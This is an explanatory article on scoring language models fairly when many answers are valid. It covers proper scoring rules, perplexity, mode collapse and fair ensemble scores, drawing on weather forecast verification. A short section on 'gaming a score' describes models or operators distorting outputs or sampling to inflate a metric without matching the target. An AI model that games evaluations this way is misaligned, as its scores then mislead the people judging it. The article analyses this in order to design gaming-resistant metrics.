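# Scoring generative models fairly when many different answers are correct

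## Background: treating a model's answers as a forecast

A large language model (LLM) computes probabilities and draws its answer from them at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This is desirable for a request such as "Name a colour", which has many correct answers. But it makes grading awkward, because the grader has to assess a distribution over answers, and any one answer shows very little of it. Meteorologists face much the same problem when they forecast a set of possible outcomes and then observe only one. Many of their methods for checking such forecasts, known as forecast verification, also apply to text.

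### The output distribution

An LLM writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_d | x, y₁, …, y_{d−1})

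Here y₁ to y_d are the d tokens of the answer. The *output distribution*, p, consists of these probabilities for every answer the model could give to the prompt. Different strings often express the same answer ("Blue." and "A common colour is blue"), so the probability of "blue" is undefined until an evaluator decides which strings to pool.

Sampling settings also affect p. The best known is temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the draw. It often has less effect than people expect. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares how people and an LLM interpret words such as "only", and reports that the LLM's responses barely changed at temperatures from 0 to 2, with 20 samples for each item and condition. Temperature has little effect when almost all the probability is on one response.

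*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put "Name a color" and 95 similar prompts to 105 models, up to eight times each. Blue made up 81% of the one-word answers to the colour question, and 77% of the replies when the models could answer at any length. These figures pool all the models, so they don't give p for any individual model.

### One output against one reference

Most people who judge a model see a single draw from p. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with LMs and found that they distrust judging a model by one output. The researchers often sample five to ten outputs to get a sense of the distribution, and one complained that a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B.

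The other side of the comparison, the *target distribution* q, is no better known. It is the distribution of answers that the model ought to match, for example how often people give each answer. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Comes Next?* that for human writing this distribution is implicit or even hypothetical. An evaluator has only one or a few *reference answers*, each a draw from q.

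The usual shortcut is to compare one output with one reference, by exact match or by counting shared words. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several speakers, makes the standard complaint that such metrics assume a unique correct response and mark down good replies that differ from it. How much this matters depends on the task. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) measured how widely human references for the same input vary in meaning, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as varied as texts picked at random from the same task). Translation scored 0.15, peer reviews 0.61, image captions 0.62, stories 0.90 and dialogue 0.92. Replies to the same conversation therefore differ nearly as much as replies to unrelated conversations, so a single reference gives almost no information about what other replies would have been acceptable.

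A small invented example shows a worse problem. When asked to "Name a colour", 60% of people say blue, 30% say red and 10% say green. Given the same prompt, the honest model samples its answers in those proportions, the collapsed model always says blue, and the uniform model says each colour a third of the time. To score a model, we draw one answer from it and one from the people, and award a point if they match. The chance of a point is the sum, over the colours, of the model's probability of saying that colour times the proportion of people who say it.

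| Model | Blue | Red | Green | Chance of matching one reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| Collapsed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The collapsed model wins, and no model could beat it. The chance of a match is an average of the people's shares, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the largest share. A longer test reduces the noise in single-reference scores, but that only makes this ranking more certain.

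Judging each output on its merits, without a reference, doesn't help either. "Blue" is a good answer when a model is asked for a colour, even if the model gives it every time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when models trained by reinforcement learning collapse onto a few outputs, no per-output quality metric can reveal the collapse, because the remaining outputs are good by that metric.

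### Three situations, three targets

Whether the ranking in the table is wrong depends on what the model should be doing. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between tasks with a single correct answer, tasks that call for coverage of many valid answers, and tasks that call for a particular distribution. This distinction matters here because q is different for each kind of task.

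Some prompts have a single correct answer that the model isn't given, such as the product of two large numbers. In that case, q puts probability 1 on that answer. Variation among the outputs is error, or at best a sign of the model's uncertainty, and a model that gives the right answer every time has not collapsed in any objectionable sense. The collapsed model would be perfect if the prompt had asked for the colour of a clear daytime sky.

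Sometimes a whole set of answers is valid and none deserves preference over the others, as when a user asks for a random city. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile", which serves that user poorly. The paper defines validity as the total probability that p gives to the valid answers. It defines diversity as e^H divided by the number of valid answers, where H is the Shannon entropy of p within the valid set (a measure of spread, here in natural logarithms). Diversity reaches its maximum of 1 only when all valid answers are equally likely, so the target is the uniform distribution over the valid set. If blue, red and green are the only valid colours, the uniform model scores 1, the honest model 0.82 and the collapsed model 0.33, so the honest model no longer ranks first. Sorensen and colleagues set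 a looser target for cases where a user wants many story ideas or hypotheses. The model should be able to produce every valid answer, even an unlikely one, but they leave the exact probabilities open.

A survey question about politics has no single correct answer because people differ, and some answers are more popular than others. The target is then the share of the population that gives each answer. In the colour example, a forecast of equal thirds would misrepresent the people as much as a forecast that everyone says blue. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats a model's failure to represent this spread as a form of miscalibration, separate from whether any single output is correct.

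The prompt "Name a colour" does not determine which of these targets applies, so the evaluator has to choose one and defend the choice. In the colour example, the target is the population's answers, which are 60% blue, 30% red and 10% green.

### What weather forecasters do

The British Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* explains that no one can observe the atmosphere in every detail and that tiny errors in the starting state grow. Forecasters therefore run the computer model a number of times from slightly different starting conditions. The complete set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and each run is a member. The aim is for every member to be equally likely. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs 50 such members and one unperturbed control four times a day, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. Generative models now produce ensembles too. *GenCast*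 (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that builds each possible course of the weather from fresh random noise, so its ensemble of forecasts is a set of samples from a generative model.

Only one outcome then happens, and nobody can rerun 12 October 2019 to see how often Typhoon Hagibis would have struck Japan. But forecasters can collect many pairs of forecast and observation and check whether they are consistent. The aim is to make the forecast as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Gneiting and colleagues stated this aim a decade before Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) adopted it in *Verification*, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) still evaluates by it. A forecast is calibrated if one cannot tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast, and sharp if its probability is concentrated. In a place where it rains on 30% of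 days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. One who announces 90% on some mornings and 5% on the rest, and for whom it then rains at those rates, is calibrated and much sharper. A third who announces only 0% or 100% and is often wrong is sharp but not calibrated, which one can discover only by comparing the forecasts with observations.

These forecasting terms apply directly to text. An ensemble member corresponds to one output, and an ensemble to a set of m outputs drawn from the model for the same prompt. The observed weather corresponds to the reference answer, and the many forecast days to many prompts. Sharpness also applies. A sharp and calibrated model narrows its answers only where the prompt gives it reason to, so sharpness does not justify collapse, though it is easy to misread it that way. Such a model answers "red" nearly every time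 when asked for the colour of a ripe tomato, but its answers vary as people's do when it is asked to name any colour.

Text evaluators can ask several people to answer the same prompt, whereas forecasters see only one outcome for each day. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore recommend using several references wherever possible, along with several samples from the model. Small samples are a problem in both fields. Li, Carver and colleagues (2023) note in *SEEDS* that weather centres can run only 10 to 50 ensemble members, while forecasting an event of 1% probability with a relative error below 10% would take a calibrated ensemble of about 10,000. In text, the honest model answers green 10% of the time, so a set of ten outputs will contain no green 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), even though the model's output distribution is exactly right.

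The choice of "truth" can also bias the score. Weather services usually score an ensemble against a single best reconstruction of what the atmosphere did. Price and colleagues warn that at short range this favours ensembles with too little spread, because the reconstruction is itself uncertain. Text evaluators create a similar but more drastic bias when they replace people's varied answers with the majority answer, because every reference then reads "blue" and the collapsed model looks flawless.

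### Too little variety, and too much

*Mode collapse* means that a model's outputs vary less than the target distribution, and *over-dispersion* means that they vary more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent outputs to the same prompt are the same answer. This is the sum of the squared probabilities, which for the people in the colour example is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing the model's collision probability by the target's gives a ratio R, where values above 1 mean collapse and values below 1 mean over-dispersion. In the example, R is 1 for the honest model, 2.17 for the collapsed one and 0.72 for the uniform one. For long texts, which hardly ever repeat word for word, the average similarity of two outputs replaces the chance of an exact repeat.

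Skobelev and colleagues call R = 1 calibrated diversity. The label is a little too generous, since a model that outputs green 60% of the time, blue 30% and red 10% also has a collision probability of 0.46. *Calibrated diversity* in the full sense requires outputs to match the target's proportions as well as its amount of variation.

Current models err mostly towards collapse. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small open models with respondents to three large opinion surveys. Before any fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition, sampled larger models repeatedly and found that GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability among human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. In the 20 categories of Parikh's census with human data, the most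 common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of people's first responses. Those people were American undergraduates from around 2004, so the gap would probably be wider with a broader population.

But collapse is not universal. When the same four small models wrote programs, Skobelev and colleagues found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models on each side of the human level. When asked to name a country, 66% of Parikh's undergraduates named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. In 2023, Giulianelli and colleagues found that the generators they tested varied more than people in stories and dialogue, but less in translation and text simplification.

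Those generators were small and had little of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which is probably part of the explanation, though the tasks and measures differ too. Parikh followed one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training stages and saw the entropy of its answers fall from 3.19 to 1.35 bits during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example responses. But fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's answers, and its effect seems to depend a lot on whose answers are used as examples. When trained on more than roughly 3,000 real survey answers, all four models in Skobelev and colleagues' study came within 10% of the human collision level.

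### Gaming a score

Models' answers can be too varied or too uniform, so a score that simply favours variety is no safer than one that favours agreement, and each can be gamed in its own way. To *game* a score is to raise it by distorting the output distribution, or the way the samples are produced, without bringing p closer to q. Forecasters call this hedging, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe as deliberately making the forecast differ from the true distribution. Proper scoring rules are scores under which forecasters gain nothing by hedging.

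Under the single-reference match, always answering blue raises the honest model's score from 46% to 60% but distorts p. An operator can also raise some scores without changing the model, by changing how its outputs are sampled. Suppose a score counts the different colours among three outputs. Three independent draws from the honest model contain all three colours only 10.8% of the time. If the operator lets the model read its earlier outputs and forbids repeats, all three colours appear every time, but the first answer, the only one most users will see, has the same distribution as before.

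A model can game a score in this sense without intent, since training against a score with an exploitable flaw is enough. Fine-tuning on human answers also raises many scores, but it is not gaming because it moves the outputs towards the target.

Scores also differ in whether higher or lower is better. For match rates and win rates, higher is better. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen treat scores as penalties, so lower is better, but other authors use the same formulas with the sign reversed. The collision ratio is best at 1, and values above or below 1 count against the model.

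## Proper scoring rules and perplexity

A *scoring rule* is a formula S(p, y) that turns a forecast p and one observed answer y into a number. A single score depends on luck, because the observed answer is a random draw from q. With many draws the luck averages out and leaves the expected score:

S(p, q) = Σ q(y) · S(p, y)

Let S(p, q) be the average score of forecast p over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities under the true distribution q. If higher scores are better, a rule is *proper* when S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for every p and q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* when every other forecast does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy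 gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956.

The single-reference match is also a scoring rule, with S(p, y) = p(y). It is improper because a model that puts all its probability on the most likely answer has a higher expected score than one that reproduces the true distribution. Making the rule proper requires adding a penalty for concentrating probability.

### The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores

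The *Brier score* does this by subtraction:

S(p, y) = 2p(y) − Σ p(k)²

The subtracted sum, over all answers k, is the model's collision probability. The expected Brier score is therefore twice the rate at which the model's outputs match people's answers, minus the rate at which they match each other. Completing the square shows that it is strictly proper:

S(p, q) = 2 Σ p(k)q(k) − Σ p(k)² = Σ q(k)² − Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

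The first sum on the right depends only on the target, so the model cannot change it. The second is a sum of squares, which is never negative and is zero only if p(k) = q(k) for every answer. The expected score is therefore highest exactly when p equals q.

If the honest model switches to always outputting blue, its match rate rises from 0.46 to 0.60, which adds 0.28 to its score. But its collision probability rises from 0.46 to 1, which subtracts 0.54, so its score falls to 0.20. The Brier score is also low for the model that outputs green 60% of the time, blue 30% and red 10%. That model has the right collision probability, but its outputs match people's answers only 27% of the time, so it scores 0.08.

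The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed answer:

S(p, y) = ln p(y)

The logarithmic score is strictly proper because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. When outcomes follow q, the expected score of p minus that of q is Σ q(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), which is at most Σ q(k)(p(k)/q(k) − 1). This upper bound can't exceed zero, because the probabilities in p add up to at most 1 and those in q to exactly 1. The amount by which p's expected score falls below q's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

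The *spherical score*, which comes from psychology, divides where the Brier score subtracts:

S(p, y) = p(y) / √(Σ p(k)²)

The spherical score's expected value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between p and q, treated as two lists of numbers. The cosine is largest when the lists point in the same direction, which for lists of probabilities means they are identical.

| Model | Match (improper) | Log | Brier | Spherical |
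|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.46 | −0.90 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | −1.10 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Collapsed | 0.60 | −∞ | 0.20 | 0.60 |

All three proper scores rank the honest model first, but the spherical score ranks the collapsed model second, above the uniform one, while the other two rank it last. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution comes first, and no real language model matches that distribution exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that the score therefore has to be chosen carefully.

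The choice of scoring rule matters most when there are many rare answers. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with 100 possible answers, one with probability 0.901 and the other 99 with 0.001 each. A forecast that puts everything on the most likely answer omits nearly a tenth of the distribution. Its expected log score is minus infinity, compared with −0.78 for the true distribution, but its Brier score is 0.802 compared with 0.812, and its spherical score is 0.9010 compared with 0.9011. Open-ended prompts often have long tails like this one, so a Brier or spherical score could miss a nearly complete collapse, because sampling noise easily hides such small differences.

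### Locality

The log score is the only one of the three that is *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the observed answer. When there are three or more possible answers, it is the only smooth proper score with this property, up to rescaling and added constants.

If a local score s(p(y)) is proper, its expected value, Σ q(k)s(p(k)), must peak at p = q. At that peak, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the expected score, so q(k) · s′(q(k)) must be the same for every answer. This must hold for every q, so x · s′(x) is constant, and therefore s(x) = a · ln x + b.

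The log score is practical for long texts because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the text that a person wrote. The model computes that probability in a single pass. The Brier and spherical scores also need the sum of p² over all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. That sum has too many terms to compute exactly, although one can estimate it by drawing outputs and counting repeats.

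The log score gives no credit for near misses. If a person answers "navy", probability on "blue" counts no more than probability on "yellow". The Brier and spherical scores share this flaw, which the CRPS and its relatives were designed to avoid.

### Perplexity

*Perplexity* is the log score of text on another scale. For reference texts with N tokens in total, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | prompt and preceding tokens))

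The logarithms for one text add up to the log of its probability, so the sum is the total log score of the references. For a given tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), N is the same for every model. Ranking models from lowest to highest perplexity therefore gives the same order as ranking them from best to worst log score, and perplexity is strictly proper in that sense. If each colour is one token, the honest model's perplexity is 2.45, the uniform model's is 3 and the collapsed model's is infinite. A perplexity of 3 means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

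If an evaluator computes a perplexity for each answer and then averages them, rather than averaging the log losses first, the score is the mean of 1/p(y), which is not proper. The honest and uniform models then tie at 3.00, and a model that outputs blue 47% of the time, red 33% and green 19% beats both with 2.68.

Pretraining also uses the log score, to train language models to predict the next token in a huge body of text. One would therefore expect a pretrained "base" model to be fairly well calibrated on human text, and later training to disturb this calibration. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. If p matches q, a model's perplexity on human text should be about the same as on its own samples. The two were nearly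 equal for the base models, but the instruction-tuned versions had very low perplexity on their own outputs and much higher perplexity on human text. This comparison is good at detecting collapse, but a model can pass it and still be wrong, as the uniform model does with a perplexity of 3 on both its own colours and people's.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) applied the log score on a much larger scale, to 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Many of the responses are simple choices, such as pressing one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it isn't. Post-training made the models' predictions of individual responses worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it is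 growing. In the Qwen family, the instruction-tuning gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Collapse can't be the whole explanation. If post-training had only given more probability to the answers the models already ranked first, those answers would have matched people's choices as often as before, but they matched less often.

Average perplexity can also hide a model's strengths on particular kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two models differ, compared Llama-7B with its chat version. The chat version's overall perplexity was more than 4 points higher, but it was the better predictor in 17 of the 26 kinds of text that the method picked out.

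### Where perplexity fails

Computing perplexity requires the probability that a model assigns to every token in a text the model didn't generate. Anyone with the model's weights can compute these probabilities, but a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide them. Perplexity is harder to compute for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it.

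Perplexity also depends on exact wording. Suppose two models name the three colours in the right proportions, but one writes "Blue." as people do and the other writes "A common colour is blue". Any strictly proper score over exact text must prefer the first model, so it can't depend on the colours alone. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) prove this in general in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They also tested 49 models with different tokenisers on multiple-choice questions, and split the log score of the correct answer into one part for replying with any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one. The first part accounted for most of the variation between tokenisers in all sixteen comparisons. Pooling the probabilities of equivalent answers before scoring avoids the problem for colours, but nobody can list every equivalent string for open-ended text, which is a strong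 reason to work with samples.

Perplexities are also hard to compare across tokenisers, because perplexity is an average per token and tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. An untrained model that gives every token equal probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary gets the best score. The usual remedy is *bits per byte*, which divides the total log score by the length of the text in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that untrained models don't tie on this measure either, and that on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. They prove that no strictly proper metric can both make untrained models tie and give identical predictions identical scores. For judging a forecast, the tie seems the right property to give up, because a vocabulary built from common English strings already contains information about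 English. An untrained model that uses it forecasts English text better than one that emits random bytes.

The decoder, the procedure that picks each token, may also change the distribution after the model has computed it. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often this removes the token that a human writer chose, using five open models and human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. Top-k sampling removed it 18% of the time with k = 10 and 8% with k = 50, and nucleus sampling removed it 8% of the time with a total of 90%. If an exclusion rate of 8% applied independently to each token, the decoder could produce only 19% of 20-token human texts. The decoded distribution would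 give all the others probability zero and a log score of minus infinity. Evaluators avoid this by scoring the raw distribution, but users never sample from that distribution. Temperature alone doesn't cause this problem, because any temperature above zero leaves every probability above zero, and an evaluator can apply it before scoring.

Even without truncation, one bad miss can dominate the result, because the log score's penalty has no limit. A model that gives probability 0.9 to each of 100 one-token references has a perplexity of 1.11. Another that gives 0.99 to 99 of them and one in a billion to the last has a perplexity of 1.24, and 95% of its penalty comes from a single answer, which might be a typing error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model, because it favours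 a more confident model only if accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. This is a fault in a test of accuracy, but a test of calibration should penalise unjustified confidence, though not without limit.

Researchers also use "perplexity" for a different measure, the perplexity of a model's outputs under a second model, the judge. The outputs come from p and the judge supplies the probabilities, so a model gets the lowest perplexity by always producing the output to which the judge assigns the highest probability. With the people's distribution as the judge, the collapsed model has a perplexity of 1.67, the honest model 2.45 and the uniform model 3.82. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives examples from real text, in which a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities and a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of "carrot"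 had the highest.

### Training on different proper scores

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, so training on any of them might produce much the same model. Shao and colleagues tested this on language models in 2024. They avoided the problem of locality by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each token in turn, so that the sum covers only the vocabulary. This remains strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution over whole texts right.

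Among translation and summarisation models trained from scratch, those trained on the log score learned fastest and ended up best, while those trained on the Brier score came last. The Brier and spherical scores worked better for fine-tuning models already trained on the log score. They raised an English–German translation model from 27.61 BLEU (a measure of word overlap with reference translations) to 28.01 and 28.07 respectively. The gains were larger when these scores replaced the log score in the instruction tuning of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Both added more than 3 BLEU points on average over four translation tasks. In open-ended question answering, they helped most with extraction and reasoning, while the log score remained better for writing and role-play.

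These gains were measured on single outputs. BLEU compares one translation with a reference, and the translations came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable output instead of sampling. This is close to the single-reference matching on which the collapsed model scores best. In the English–German experiment, the log score on test data fell markedly while BLEU rose. A plausible explanation is that the models became sharper by giving less probability to rare wordings, which the Brier and spherical scores penalize only slightly.

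Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to forecast yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. For each of 7,076 training questions, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and the training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. The runs differed only in the scoring rule, which was log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) or Beta(8,8). Beta(2,8) puts extra weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The rules scored probabilities that the model stated, not its output distribution p, so the results apply to open-ended text only by analogy.

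They then tested the models on 965 new questions. The Brier score here is the squared error of the stated probability, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Discrimination is the chance that a model assigned a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

| Trained on | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
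|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No extra training | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with each score improved the original model, but by different amounts. Beta(8,8) barely changed the calibration error, perhaps because only 28.5% of the events happened and this score gives little weight to forecasts far from 50%. After training, the average reasoning length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the comparison doesn't hold computing effort constant.

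The small gap between the log and Brier models is mostly chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the two runs with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and discrimination was identical. The Brier-trained models still made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random variation between forecasts. Low random variation matters most to someone who asks for a single forecast, because averaging several forecasts would remove much of the variation.

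## Fair scores computed from a few samples

Many services return only finished text, so an evaluator can't look up p. The evaluator can instead sample the model several times and estimate the probability of blue as the share of blue outputs. A *plug-in score* is a proper score applied to these observed shares. The shares are right on average, but the plug-in score is not itself proper, and with few outputs it can rank a collapsed model above one that matches people exactly.

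### Why small ensembles favour collapse

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives the simplest case. An event has probability 1/4, and the ensemble has a single member, which is either "yes" or "no". Ferro uses the Brier score as a loss, so a correct forecast scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. A forecaster whose member is always "no" is wrong only when the event happens, so the expected loss is 1/4. An honest forecaster draws the member from the true probability, so it is "yes" a quarter of the time. It is wrong if it is "yes" and the event doesn't happen (3/16), or if it is "no" and the event does happen (3/16), so the honest forecaster's expected loss is 3/8, which is worse than the loss from always ruling the event out.

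Larger ensembles weaken this effect. Let p̂(k) be the share of answer k among m independent outputs. The average of p̂(k) is p(k), but the average of its square is p(k)² + p(k)(1 − p(k))/m, because chance fluctuations raise the average of a square. With the Brier score written as before, so that higher is better, summing over the answers gives:

expected plug-in score = Brier score of p − (1 − C)/m

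Here C is the model's collision probability. The last term unfairly penalizes variety. It is zero for the collapsed model, whose outputs always match, and grows as the outputs become more varied. It arises because the sum of squared shares compares each output with all the outputs, including itself. An output always matches itself, so a small ensemble makes a varied model look more repetitive than it is.

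The table shows the formula's results for the three colour models and for a fourth, which answers blue 80% of the time, red 20% of the time and never green.

| Model | 1 output | 2 outputs | 3 outputs | 10 outputs | Brier score of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −0.08 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| No green | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Collapsed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
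| Uniform | −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

With two outputs, the collapsed model narrowly beats the honest one, 0.20 to 0.19, and the model without green beats both. No model that samples independently can score above 0.24. With three outputs, the honest model beats the collapsed one but still loses to the model without green. Even with ten outputs, the best strategy is to shift the proportions to about 63% blue, 30% red and 7% green.

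The bias affects rare answers most. For a yes-or-no event, the formula implies that a forecaster should never predict anything with a probability of 1/(2m) or less. In *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, Ferro (2017) shows that with 50 members and an event that happens 1% of the time, the best-scoring ensemble never contains the event. The bias may not matter much in weather forecasting. When Ferro corrected it for two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the scores fell by about 5% and the better forecast usually stayed ahead. But open-ended prompts can have many rare answers, and few evaluators draw 50 outputs for each prompt.

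The direction of the bias depends on the score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson, 2015) studies the log score, which forecasters often compute by fitting a bell curve to the ensemble. This version favours ensembles that are too spread out. A likely reason is that a few members sometimes fall close together by chance, which makes the curve too narrow, and the log score heavily penalises a narrow curve that misses the reference. Applying the log score directly to the share of ensemble members giving each answer is useless, because any reference missing from the ensemble scores minus infinity.

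Plug-in scores also favour whichever model the evaluator samples more. Siegert and colleagues made a worse copy of a seasonal temperature forecast by adding a constant error. On the plug-in log score, the worse copy with more than 20 members beat the original with fewer than 10. The same happens in the colour example, where the uniform model scores 0.27 with ten outputs and the honest model scores only 0.19 with two.

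### Fair scores, and why one output is not enough

A *fair score* removes the bias. Its expected value over both the random outputs and the random reference is best when the model draws its outputs from q. In other words, averaging a fair score over all the ensembles a model might produce gives a proper score for p. A fair score is strictly fair if no distribution other than q does equally well.

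This definition assumes that the outputs are independent draws from p. Some assumption like this is necessary, because a forecaster who could choose the ensemble freely would submit the one with the best expected score against people's answers instead of a random sample. A fair score can therefore encourage a forecaster who already samples at random to sample from the right distribution, but it can't encourage random sampling itself.

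Ferro shows that with a single output the only fair scores are trivial. As with exact match, a model's expected score is an average over its answers, weighted by p, so the model maximises it by always giving the answer with the highest expected score. A model that matches the distribution of people's answers can tie with this only if every answer people give has the same expected score. For that to be true whatever the distribution, the score can't depend on the output at all.

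So no score computed from one output per prompt can reward calibrated diversity. Exact match gives the collapsed model 0.60 and the honest one 0.46. Switching to word overlap with the reference, a judge's rating or pass@1 (the chance that a single output is judged correct) doesn't help. These are all averages weighted by p, so a model can maximise them by giving one answer every time. The plug-in Brier score has the same problem, because with one output the sum of squared shares is always 1 and the score is twice the match score minus 1.

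Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner (2023) prove in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* that one output from the model is never enough for a strictly proper comparison, however many references the evaluator has. More prompts don't help either if the evaluator scores each prompt separately and averages the results. The evaluator could instead pool the outputs from many prompts and measure their overall variety, but a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt could still look varied.

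### The two-output Brier score

A second output is enough to fix the problem. Both parts of the Brier score are match rates, one with the reference and one between outputs, so an evaluator can draw two outputs and calculate:

score = 1 if the first output matches the reference, plus 1 if the second does, minus 1 if the two outputs match each other

The expected value of this score is exactly the Brier score of p, so the score is strictly fair. In the colour example, the honest model beats the collapsed one by 0.46 to 0.20 on the same two outputs for which the plug-in score ranked the collapsed model higher.

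With more outputs, the score becomes twice the share of outputs that match the reference, minus the share of output pairs that match each other. This score differs from the plug-in score only in that it doesn't count an output as matching itself. A similar correction for numerical forecasts gives the adjusted CRPS.

A score from one prompt is very noisy. It is 1 if at least one output matches the reference, 0 if neither matches and the outputs differ, and −1 if neither matches and the outputs are the same. The honest model gets these scores 68%, 11% and 22% of the time. If every prompt were like the colour prompt, and the evaluator used the same references for both models, the gap between the honest and collapsed models would reach two standard errors after about 60 prompts.

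One match scores as much as two. If the reference is blue, the pair "blue, green" gets 1, just like "blue, blue". Ferro shows that fair scores for yes-or-no events must have this property. When an event is so rare that an ensemble almost never contains it more than once, an honest forecaster will still occasionally include it when it doesn't happen. If that single false alarm lowered the score, the forecaster would do better by never including the event. A fair score therefore has to give an ensemble with one wrong member the same score as a perfect one.

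This causes trouble in training because, when every member but one equals the observation, the score no longer depends on the last member and so provides no signal for improving it. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a machine-learned weather model, deals with this by mixing a little of the plug-in score into the fair one, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) uses the same "almost fair" mixture. The mixture slightly biases the model towards collapse. With two outputs and a 5% share of the plug-in Brier score, the best colour model would answer green 9.4% of the time instead of 10%.

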